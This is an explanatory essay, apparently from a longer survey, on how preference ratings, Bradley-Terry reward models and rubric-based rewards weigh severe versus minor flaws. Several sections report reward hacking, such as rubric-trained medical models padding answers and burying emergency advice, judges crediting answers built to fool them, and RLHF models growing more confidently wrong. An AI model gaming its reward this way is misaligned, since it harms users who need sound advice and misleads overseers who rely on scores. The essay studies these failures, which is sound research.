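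Developers could train an AI reviewer on resolved comments, but a comment's resolved status doesn't show whether the finding was right. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, a developer dismisses a finding by resolving its thread, and the tool also resolves the thread once the developer has fixed the problem.

Unresolved comments are just as mixed. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions, all with replies, of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment and usually made the change without closing the thread. In 112 the code was intentional, in 67 the AI was wrong, and in 25 the developer agreed but put the work off. Developers dismissed the comment as having little value in only 11. About 93 percent of the unresolved comments had no replies, so most have no recorded reason.

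If an AI reviewer earned one point for each resolved comment, the rates in the Python projects would give it an average of 0.74 points for a maintainability comment and 0.67 for a functional one. Comments about bugs would earn slightly less than comments about naming or layout, although severity scales rank bugs higher. The reviewer could earn more by writing several easy corrections than by reporting one difficult security problem. Atlassian's decision to concentrate on comments that developers act on creates a milder version of this incentive and plausibly explains part of why design comments are left to people.

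Developers could keep much of the information these labels lose by saving the comments with the verdict. METR's form asked for a decision, a reason and a percentage of progress, so its answers distinguish a working patch with poor style from one that breaks other code. Projects that follow Conventional Comments already produce similar records, because software can read their comment labels and blocking tags. Their review histories would contain labelled flaws and an overall verdict from the same reviewer, which preference datasets rarely do. With enough of these histories, a researcher could test whether, among changes with no blocking comments, those with ten nits pass as often as those with no nits.

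## How ratings of flawed answers train a reward model

Developers usually train a reward model on raters' choices between two answers, so it sees the answers but no list of their flaws.

### From choices to rewards

The standard method is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model for ranking things from pairwise contests. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward and that a rater's chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

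P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. The logistic function on the right turns the gap r_A − r_B, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap increases.

Suppose many raters compare the untidy file function (answer A, with six minor flaws) with the insecure one (answer B, with one major flaw), and 60 percent prefer A. For each choice, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. Averaged over the raters, this is

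loss = −0.6 × ln(P) − 0.4 × ln(1 − P)

The loss is lowest when P is 0.6. Solving the first formula for the gap then gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

| Share of raters who prefer A | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 100% | grows without limit |

When every rater prefers A, widening the gap between A's and B's rewards always lowers the loss, so there is no best value. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, therefore add a regularisation term, a penalty on large rewards equal to λ/2 times the sum of their squares. The gap in a unanimous comparison then stops at a limit set by the developer's choice of λ, about 3.9 if λ is 0.01 and about 5.8 if λ is 0.001.

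This calculation doesn't include how much harm a flaw does. If raters compared answer A with a copy that had one more misspelt comment, they would probably all choose A. With λ at 0.01, the misspelling would produce a gap of 3.9, nearly ten times the gap for the security hole that split the raters 60 to 40. Gap size matters later because developers usually also penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point, and a small gain in reward may not outweigh the penalty.

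In real reward models, the gap between two answers' rewards follows rater agreement only loosely. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, with at least one of them feeling strongly, in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. These pairs would have smaller gaps if the gap followed agreement, but using the gap to identify them worked slightly worse than guessing for Bradley-Terry models, with scores between 0.44 and 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5.

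One possible reason is that developers commonly replace raters' labels with the majority choice, which turns a 60–40 split into a unanimous one and raises the target gap from 0.41 to whatever the regularisation allows. But Zhang and colleagues also trained models on every individual label, and these did no better. Each pair has only a few raters, so the model has to predict from the text whether people would disagree. The formula describes the gap that unlimited ratings of each pair would produce, and in practice the gap may not closely follow either agreement or harm.

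### Choices with a strength attached

Training a reward model on raters' choices leaves out what they record about how severe the flaws are. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT this way, so the training did not use contractors' answers about nitpicks and missed severe problems.

Asking raters how much better one answer is recovers some of this information. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five raters compare each pair and call the winner slightly better, better or much better, scored as 1, 2 or 3. Under the guidelines, "slightly better" is for small differences in clarity or formatting between answers that are equally correct and follow instructions equally well, while a correct answer is "much better" than an incorrect one. A rater who noticed the faulty path check would have to call the secure function much better, however untidy it was.

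Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the strength of a rater's preference. The margin version requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the other answer's by roughly that strength. The scaled version multiplies the loss for each choice by the strength, so one "much better" choice has the same effect as three "slightly better" choices.

Scaling votes by preference strength can reverse a majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters find the insecure function slightly better because it is tidy, and the 40 percent who notice the security flaw find the secure one much better. Plain Bradley-Terry training scores the insecure function 0.41 higher. With scaling, the votes for the secure function count for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and those for the insecure one count for 0.6, so the secure function scores ln(1.2/0.6), or 0.69, higher. But the maximum strength is 3, so a vote based on a flaw that could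 expose a company's files counts only three times as much as one based on a slight formatting preference.

On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the scaled version scored 92.7 percent, and the plain and margin versions both scored 91.5. The scaled version did better than the plain one on safety and on choosing between good and very good chat answers. On maths and code, where one answer is right and the other wrong, the plain version scored higher, 97.9 against 96.0. Preference strength seems to have helped least where the flaws were most clear-cut, although differences this small could partly reflect other details of training.

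Wang and colleagues' data cleaning could also hide serious flaws. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar ratings, and they dropped the pair if these were more than two points apart or if the average rounded to zero. If one rater finds the security hole and calls the secure function much better, while three others miss it and call the insecure one slightly better, the procedure discards the first rating as an outlier and trains the model to prefer the insecure function. The cleaning raised agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement is a poor guide to quality when most raters miss the same flaw.

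Raters could also mark both answers as invalid if the problems were egregious, and Wang and colleagues left those ratings out. Excluding them is reasonable for a preference dataset, but it removes some of the worst flaws from the training data.

The raters explained their choices in writing, and these explanations can describe flaws that preference strength doesn't capture. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write an explanation before naming the better answer, and it scored 88.1 percent on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 percent for the same kind of model trained only to name the better answer. The training data had only about 6,600 tasks and the explanations were free-form, so training on a larger set of structured flaw lists might work better.

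### Raters who follow different rules

Suppose 60 percent of raters reject any function with a security hole, and the other 40 percent add up penalties, counting a critical flaw as five minor ones. The first group prefers answer A, and the second narrowly prefers answer B. A third answer, C, is secure but has sixty minor flaws. The first group prefers C to B, the second prefers B to C, and both prefer A to C.

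No set of three rewards fits all these choices. If raters compare every pair equally often and B's reward is set to 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for A and −0.31 for C. The model therefore ranks the insecure function above the untidiest secure one, although 60 percent of raters would choose the secure one. It also predicts that 78 percent of raters prefer A to B, when only 60 percent do. Neither group's rule produces this ranking with these gaps.

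Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters' choices depend on something the reward model can't observe, such as who the rater is or which rule they follow, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by *Borda count*, an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. In this example, A wins 100 percent of its comparisons with C and 60 percent with B, an average of 80 percent. B averages 40 percent, and C averages 30 percent because it always loses to A.

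Borda count tends to give too little weight to extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but greatly harms the few who need the grant. The same pattern applies to a critical flaw that matters only to some users, such as those who run the file function on a public server.

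The problem disappears if raters disagree by the same amount on every answer, because the reward model then ranks answers by average preference. Flawed answers probably break this condition. Raters will disagree little about a clean answer but much more about one with a hidden security hole, because only some of them will find it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested blended rules on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters judged half the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one when the request was a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The table also shows how often each model agreed with raters about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

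| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of rewards, scored by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of rewards, scored by the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both sets fell between the two rules. The last two rows use the method that gives the paper its title, which predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer. Scoring an answer by the bottom of its range works somewhat like a veto, because an answer that some raters would strongly reject gets a low score however many others like it. This more than halved the harmful choices compared with using the average, without reducing helpfulness accuracy. These figures describe the choices of reward models,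 and Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with those models.

Many disagreements between raters have little to do with serious flaws. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of divisive pairs by cause, allowing several causes for each. Answer length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors played a part in 14 and 24 percent. They suggest that errors divide raters because some are hard to detect and people judge their impact differently. A model that predicts a range of rewards can help identify divisive answers, but not whether raters disagree about a security hole or the number of bullet points.

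### Critical flaws that rarely appear

In plain Bradley-Terry training, each comparison pushes the two answers' rewards apart with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model already gave to the rater's choice. That strength never exceeds 1, whether the losing answer has a misspelt comment or deletes the user's files. If a critical flaw decides 50 of 10,000 comparisons, those 50 can supply only a small part of the total push.

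The best-fitting penalty for a critical flaw is large even when the flaw is rare, as long as raters agree about all 50 comparisons. But the reward model has to learn to recognise the flaw in new answers from only those 50 examples, and failing to learn this barely raises its average loss. This is an inference from the formula. Testing it would require an experiment that varies only the number of pairs with a critical flaw.

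The closest evidence comes from CriticGPT, a critic model trained mostly on programs in which contractors had planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. This is only indirect evidence about how a reward model scores flawed answers, because CriticGPT's task was to report errors, not to score answers.

One possible remedy is to add serious flaws to the training data. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics without planted bugs, the critics did far worse in automatic tests on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that raters agreed less when they had no known bug to look for, which produced a worse reward model.

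### Scores and separate attributes

Developers can instead train a reward model on scores, penalising the squared error in its predictions of each rater's score. The best prediction is then the raters' average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this recovers the average value people place on an answer, even when their reasons are hidden, and that no method can always recover it from choices alone.

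The scale limits this advantage. Suppose nine in ten raters assume the code is for a private script and give the insecure function 5 out of 5, while the tenth assumes it is for a public server and gives it 1. Everyone gives the untidy secure function 4. The insecure function wins with an average of 4.6, because a rater who considers it a disaster can't go below 1. The secure function would win if more than a quarter of raters gave the insecure one a 1, whereas with training on choices, more than half would have to prefer the secure one. A wider scale would give more weight to a minority who see great harm, but also to raters who exaggerate.

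Wang and colleagues could directly compare training on scores with training on choices because the same raters had also scored each answer in HelpSteer2 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A model trained only on helpfulness scores got 93.0 percent on RewardBench, close to the 92.7 percent for a model trained with scaled Bradley-Terry. Training the helpfulness model further on scaled choices raised its result to 93.7 percent. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases, so the choices contained information that was not in the scores.

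Training on all five attributes gave 92.4 percent, slightly less than helpfulness alone. Separate scores still let a developer, rather than the raters, decide how much correctness counts relative to verbosity. But someone then has to choose the weights, and a correctness score doesn't distinguish one major error from several minor ones.

Models trained on scores are also easier to interpret. A prediction of 4 on HelpSteer2's scale of 0 to 4 means "perfectly helpful". The rewards from Wang and colleagues' best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on the test answers, and each can be interpreted only by comparing it with the rewards of other answers to the same request.

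### A separate reward for each kind of error

In an earlier experiment, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers marked errors in answers that a small language model wrote from supplied passages. The three categories of error were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information. The researchers trained one reward model for each category and combined the three with fixed weights. For comparison, they trained a single reward model on the same workers' ordinary choices between answers. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question.

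The relevance reward applies to each part of a sentence, and the factual accuracy reward applies to each whole sentence. With the default weights, a false sentence receives −0.5 instead of +0.5, and an irrelevant part receives −0.3 instead of +0.3. One false sentence therefore lowers the total reward as much as about 1.7 irrelevant parts. Severity within a category doesn't affect the reward, so a wrong middle name lowers it as much as a wrong answer to the whole question.

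Training on separate errors produced answers with fewer false statements and more complete information than training on choices. Training on choices also reduced false statements, but it made the model's answers more irrelevant, repetitive and incoherent than they were at the start. Workers comparing overall quality preferred the answers from training on separate errors in 30.5 percent of cases and those from training on choices in 24.5 percent, and called the rest ties. With only 200 examples, that difference could easily be due to chance.

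Part of the advantage may come from more consistent labels, since workers agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better. The reward model for missing information picked the more complete answer 70.9 percent of the time, while the single reward model matched workers' overall choices 57.2 percent of the time.

Wu and colleagues also varied the weight on relevance, retraining the language model each time. The table shows the share of text that the reward models classified as free of each kind of error.

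| Weight on relevance | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 110 |

A heavier penalty for irrelevant text made the answers shorter and less accurate. Wu and colleagues think the model stopped drawing on the passages, which it had used for both background and facts. When they removed the relevance reward, the answers became about 75% longer because the model copied large parts of the passages.

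The experiment used a model that was small even by 2023 standards, and the same reward models were used to train it and to produce the scores in the table. Still, it is direct evidence that the weight on one kind of flaw can change how often other kinds appear in a trained model's answers. More recent systems often score answers against written criteria with preset weights instead.

### From the raters' weights to the model's habits

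If raters rarely notice confident falsehoods, training on their ratings should increase a model's confidence more than its accuracy. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the most assertive answers. The researchers looked for this effect of training by comparing Llama 2 13B, a chatbot that Meta trained with RLHF, with the other models in the study. At the same rated quality, Llama 2's answers were more assertive. Answers from Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning, were the least assertive for their quality.

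Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the two models differ in size, training data and many other ways. A cleaner test would compare copies of one model trained with and without RLHF. Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after RLHF and found that people made more mistakes when judging the answers written after it, which is consistent with the preliminary evidence.

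The training algorithm also affects which of the raters' preferences reach the finished model. Wang and colleagues used their preference data to train Llama 3.1 70B with several algorithms. Direct preference optimization, which learns from the choices without a separate reward model, made the model's answers about 13 percent shorter. REINFORCE, which repeatedly generates answers and adjusts the model according to their rewards, made them 27 percent longer, even though the guidelines told raters to penalise unnecessary length. The longer answers also scored much better in automatic tests, including one that corrects for length, so the extra text may have been useful.

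## Rewards computed directly from severity weights

Developers can also compute a reward directly from the flaws, without using ratings. A judge, usually a language model, checks an answer for particular faults or merits, and a written formula converts its verdicts into a number. Anyone can see how much each flaw lowers the reward, and a developer can change that amount without collecting new ratings. But a model produces a huge variety of answers during training, and some can exploit weaknesses in the formula that would hardly matter if it were used only for evaluation.

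### From a rubric to a reward

The usual starting point is a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one task, often with a weight on each. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Other language models wrote a separate rubric for each question from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. They labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall is a mistake to avoid, but the rubric words it positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns the 0.9 by not making the mistake.

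During training, the model writes 16 answers to the same question. A judge, GPT-4o mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion, yes or no, and the reward is

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Dividing by the total keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a question with twenty criteria has no more influence than one with seven. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

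Suppose the rubric for the file function gave a correct path check an essential weight of 1.0 and six points of tidiness an optional weight of 0.3 each, for a total of 2.8. The untidy but secure function would score 1.0, for a reward of 0.36, and the tidy but insecure one would score 1.8, for a reward of 0.64. The model would learn to write the insecure function, because an essential criterion is worth only 3.3 optional ones.

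### A computed sum or one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues compared this sum with a method in which the judge does the weighing. It reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Because the judge doesn't output its weights, we can't tell how many optional criteria equal an essential one.

The single rating did better overall. It beat a judge that used no rubric by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and by 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed sums give the developer more control but can be brittle.

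The importance labels themselves seemed to matter little. In a further test, the researchers trained the model on rubrics with parts missing and scored it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations not used in training.

| Rubric used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 37.2% |
| Without importance labels | 38.8% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Removing the lesser criteria lowered scores, while removing the labels did not. The researchers give no margins of error, so the small advantage of unlabelled rubrics may be noise. They suspect that pitfalls written by a language model were too vague to penalise bad answers, since predicting a model's worst mistakes often takes human expertise. Another possible reason is that good answers tend to meet both essential and optional criteria, so the weights rarely change which answer wins. Freitag and colleagues found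 something similar in translation, where ranking systems by major errors alone gave almost the same order as the full score.

### Points set by physicians

HealthBench's own rubrics have a wider range of weights, which physicians set. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows HealthBench's scoring rules, describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, excluding 0, with negative points for things an answer should not do. A judge model decides whether each criterion is met. A conversation's score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, including deductions, divided by the maximum possible.

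A physician can therefore make one criterion count ten times as much as another. Serious errors can push a score below zero. If a rubric has criteria worth 10, 5 and −8 points, an answer that meets only the last two scores −3 out of 15, or −0.2. HealthBench averages the scores for all conversations before limiting the result to between 0 and 1, so a negative score for a harmful answer can offset part of the score for a good one.

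Training formulas often limit how low an answer's score can go. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards, gives the standard version, which replaces any negative reward with 0. Once an answer's reward has fallen to 0, further flaws don't lower it.

Physicians' rubrics were no better for training than those written by a language model. Gunjal and colleagues trained one copy of their model on each kind, and the copies scored 34.8 and 35.9 percent, respectively, on HealthBench. Both copies learned from a single overall rating by the judge, however, so the result doesn't show whether the physicians' point values would work better if they were summed to compute the reward.

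### Rewards for each word of a translation

Translation researchers can use severity labels as rewards more directly, because automatic tools already mark errors as minor, major or critical. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used one such tool, xCOMET, in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. Every word inside a marked error received the reward for that error's severity, and every other word received the reward for correct text. A single score for the sentence would not identify which words were wrong.

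The researchers compared five mappings from severity to reward on English-to-French translation. Each run started from the same NLLB model, already fine-tuned on example translations. The last column of the table gives the results on COMET-22, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Mapping | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
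| Standard MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Standard weights reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Any error counts the same | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Gradual | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Gradual reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

The standard MQM weights brought no gain over fine-tuning, although a ratio close to 1:5 best matched ESA raters' scores. Weights that describe how people judge translations are therefore not necessarily good for training a translation model.

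Ramos and colleagues think the gradual mapping worked best because sudden jumps in the reward, such as the drop from −5 to −25, make learning unstable. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reversed gradual mapping has the same step sizes in the opposite order and did no better than fine-tuning. The gradual mapping gives a minor error 4 points less than a correct word and a major error 6 points less, so a major error counts 1.5 times as much as a minor one, compared with three times as much under the reversed mapping.

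The sign of the rewards may also matter. The gradual mapping gives every extra word a positive reward, even inside a critical error, so long translations score well. With the standard weights, an extra word can only lose points, and leaving out a difficult phrase carries no penalty if the tool marks only words that are present. But the reversed standard weights also reward every word outside a critical error, and they did by far the worst, so positive rewards alone are not enough. The comparison covers only one language pair and one model, too little to distinguish between these explanations.

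Two professional translators rated 200 English-to-German sentences from models trained in different ways. They scored the model trained with word-by-word rewards, using the gradual mapping, about 2 points out of 100 higher than the model that was only fine-tuned. A single reward for the whole sentence did about as well as word-by-word rewards. On a newer test with longer texts and a stronger model, word-by-word rewards beat the single reward by 2.3 points, and the advantage was larger for long passages. The translators did not compare the five mappings, so only automatic measures show which was best.

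### Making up for a serious error with easy points

One rubric published by Gunjal and colleagues shows how a weighted sum could harm a patient. The question asked is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with dangerously acidic blood. The usual formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications.

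This rubric has a total weight of 5.3. An answer that gives the safe dose without explanation earns 1.0 for the dose and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall, for a reward of 0.36. Another answer applies the formula, uses the patient's readings, says that severe acidosis needs cautious treatment, warns of overcorrection and then recommends all 780 units. It misses the safe dose but earns 2.9, for a reward of 0.55, so the model would learn to prefer the dangerous answer.

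*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this kind of failure by training two sizes of the Qwen3 model on medical questions, with a weighted sum as the reward, and scoring the results in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the rubrics used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states clearly that someone needs emergency care.

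In the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria. One of them is that the answer shouldn't bury its advice to see a doctor. In another case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

The paper attributes this to how easily the model can meet each criterion. Recognising an emergency and reminding someone to drink water may earn the same reward, but the model can add the reminder almost every time, whereas recognising the emergency takes clinical reasoning it doesn't reliably have.

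They checked this explanation without any training, by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary and risky test did not lower the reward. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they only reworded an answer.

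They also ruled out other causes. Training with a tighter length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, and changing the criteria's weights left it at 25.3. Fine-tuning the model on example answers from the same dataset, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the questions and examples weren't the cause.

Scores on each field's own test of appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved, though they suggest that a model may work extra material into a piece of writing but only add it to the end of medical advice.

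The evidence is limited because AI judges scored both measures and the models were small. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar reversal. Its trained model beat the original on the rubric reward, but judges of the same quality preferred the original when they compared the answers without a rubric. The paper attributes this to flaws that the rubrics didn't mention, such as padding and imprecise facts. A flaw that no criterion covers has a weight of zero however severe it is, so judging the criteria better can't fix the problem.

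In a plain sum, an answer can earn credit for a criterion that makes sense only if an earlier one is met. For example, it can earn credit for explaining a drug's side effects even when it has recommended the wrong drug. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) links the criteria in a graph and adjusts each one's credit according to the criteria it depends on. The result lies between a sum and a veto, because a failed criterion removes only the credit that depends on it.

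### Rewards with a veto

Meta used an early form of veto in 2023 to train Llama 2, with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. If an answer's safety score fell below a threshold, that score replaced the helpfulness score, so being helpful could no longer raise the reward. Among answers below the threshold, safer ones still earned a higher reward.

Later systems apply vetoes to rubric criteria but differ in how much a violation cancels. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels all credit, for both the final answer and the other criteria. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, breaking a strict criterion gives a penalty score only to the group of criteria it belongs to. The reward is a weighted average over the groups, so a good score in another group can still offset the penalty.

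*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a veto with a weighted sum. Criteria are either essential or additional, and the judge can give partial credit. The reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. It is also zero if the answer gets stuck repeating itself, mixes languages or exceeds a length limit. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum. Under this rule, the insecure file function would get zero and the untidy one would still get 0.36.

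Yu and colleagues at Huawei used three datasets to train a model that answers questions about images, and averaged its results over 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before training. It scored 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with their method, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with training that checks only the final answer. They changed the criteria, the judging and the combining rule together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the veto's effect.

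### Sparse rewards and false alarms

GRPO compares answers within a group, so the model learns nothing from a question if a veto gives every answer in the group the same reward. Suppose a model passes all the essential criteria in 2 percent of its answers to a hard question. In a group of eight, the chance that at least one answer avoids the veto is about 15 percent. The model learns nothing from the other 85 percent of groups, even if some of their answers came closer to being good.

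*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that when every criterion for a question was merged into one all-or-nothing requirement, about two thirds of the groups received identical rewards. The trained model's coverage was also lower, at 33.5 compared with 35.0 when several requirements were kept separate.

A weighted sum produces fewer ties than a pass-or-fail check. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail check has only two reward levels, while a rubric with different weights can have many. Some developers also replace the judge's yes or no with the probability it gives to "yes", which in principle separates answers that would otherwise tie. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), the benefit is limited because a confident judge's probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

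A veto also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained agreed with the reference labels on 95.0 percent of criteria but got every criterion right for only 87.3 percent of answers, even though each answer had only about three criteria. The reference labels came from a vote among stronger models, so the error rate against human experts could be higher. With 7.5 criteria per answer, the average in the data of Gunjal and colleagues, a judge with the same accuracy on each criterion would get every criterion right for about 68 percent of answers if its errors were independent.

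Those medical rubrics have about 2.3 essential criteria per question. If the judge wrongly failed one essential criterion in twenty, a veto would remove the entire reward from about 11 percent of answers that met them all. Under the weighted sum, each such mistake would remove only about 18 percent of the available points. *Rubric-Grounded RL* adds that random errors average out when a reward sums many criteria. Consistent errors don't average out, and a model in training can learn to exploit them.

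The opposite mistake is to miss a serious flaw, so the veto doesn't apply. Yu and colleagues tested how often this happens by giving their judge 1,000 bad answers, 250 of each of four kinds. The judge wrongly gave credit to 18.0 percent of the answers designed to fool it, 11.5 percent of those that reasoned about the problem but never stated a final answer, and 5.6 percent of the plausible wrong answers.

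They have the judge only copy out the relevant value, such as a time or a number, and let an ordinary program compare it with the correct one. Without that program, the rate for deceptive answers rose to 21.2 percent. This method works only for flaws that a program can check. A test could catch the faulty path check by trying to open a file in /safedir-private, but no simple program can tell whether medical advice buries the urgent part.

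### Changing only the combining rule

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also contains the most direct comparison of sums and vetoes, because it converts the same medical criteria into rewards in different ways. In one version, the researchers sorted the criteria for each question into two to five groups, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earned a group's weight only if it met every criterion in the group. Their own method rewrites each group as a single description and adds a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer says. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

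| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups that must hold together, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score from the judge for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| All criteria in one rewritten group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

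Changing the weights made no difference, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A strict veto doesn't seem necessary, because giving partial credit for each group worked as well (36.3). So did asking the judge for one overall score, which also did best for Gunjal and colleagues. In the better rewards, no single criterion earns points by itself.

None of the rewards brought appropriateness back to the original model's level. The groups' scores are still added together, so a model that has failed one group can earn more by adding material for another. Answers from the researchers' own method were still about three times as long as the original model's, and without a rubric, the two AI judges disagreed about whether that method had improved on the original. The original model's high appropriateness score is partly due to caution, since its answers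 missed most of the detailed requirements.

The result held for general dialogue but only partly for science. In science, grouping the criteria in their original wording or asking for one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting the groups recovered 7.5. The researchers think science criteria, such as deriving a particular energy, are so demanding that checking several at once overburdens a judge.

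*From Structure to Validity* (2026) seems to suggest otherwise. It kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and tried several ways of combining them, including importance weights from 1 to 5 and a hierarchy of criteria. None of them consistently improved the evaluation of answers. But that study scored existing answers, whereas a model in training keeps producing new ones and shifts towards whatever scores well. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction about judging errors, which they say only add noise when the answers are fixed but become an incentive during training. The combining rule could likewise have little effect on which of two ordinary answers wins, but a large effect once a model has had hundreds of rounds to look for easy points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the fall in appropriateness came within the first 50 steps of training.

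### Whether AI judges weigh severity as experts do

All of these formulas depend on the judge's labels, and AI judges appear to compress the severity scale at both ends. Wang compared AI judges with three human experts on a nine-level scale for factual errors that runs from 0 to 4. In an audit of 340 answers, 33.5 percent of the AI judges' scores of 2, the middle of the scale, were too severe. The figure for the experts was 13.7 percent, though it comes from a different sample. At the severe end, the AI judges gave similar scores to errors that the experts told apart.

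For a reward, this would shrink the effective weight ratio, even though the developer's weights stayed the same. If a judge scores a small slip at 2 when it deserves 1, and a fabrication at 3 when it deserves 4, the fabrication lowers the reward by 1.5 times as much as the slip instead of four times. This is an inference from Wang's scores, which the study did not use to train a model.

AI judges do better at ranking. On individual answers, their scores correlated with each expert's at between 0.77 and 0.80, and the experts' and AI judges' rankings of 15 models by their pattern of severe errors correlated at 0.89. Rubrics also seem to help. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of various sizes compare physician-approved answers with deliberately altered versions. A rubric made every judge more likely to prefer the approved answer, and small judges gained the most.

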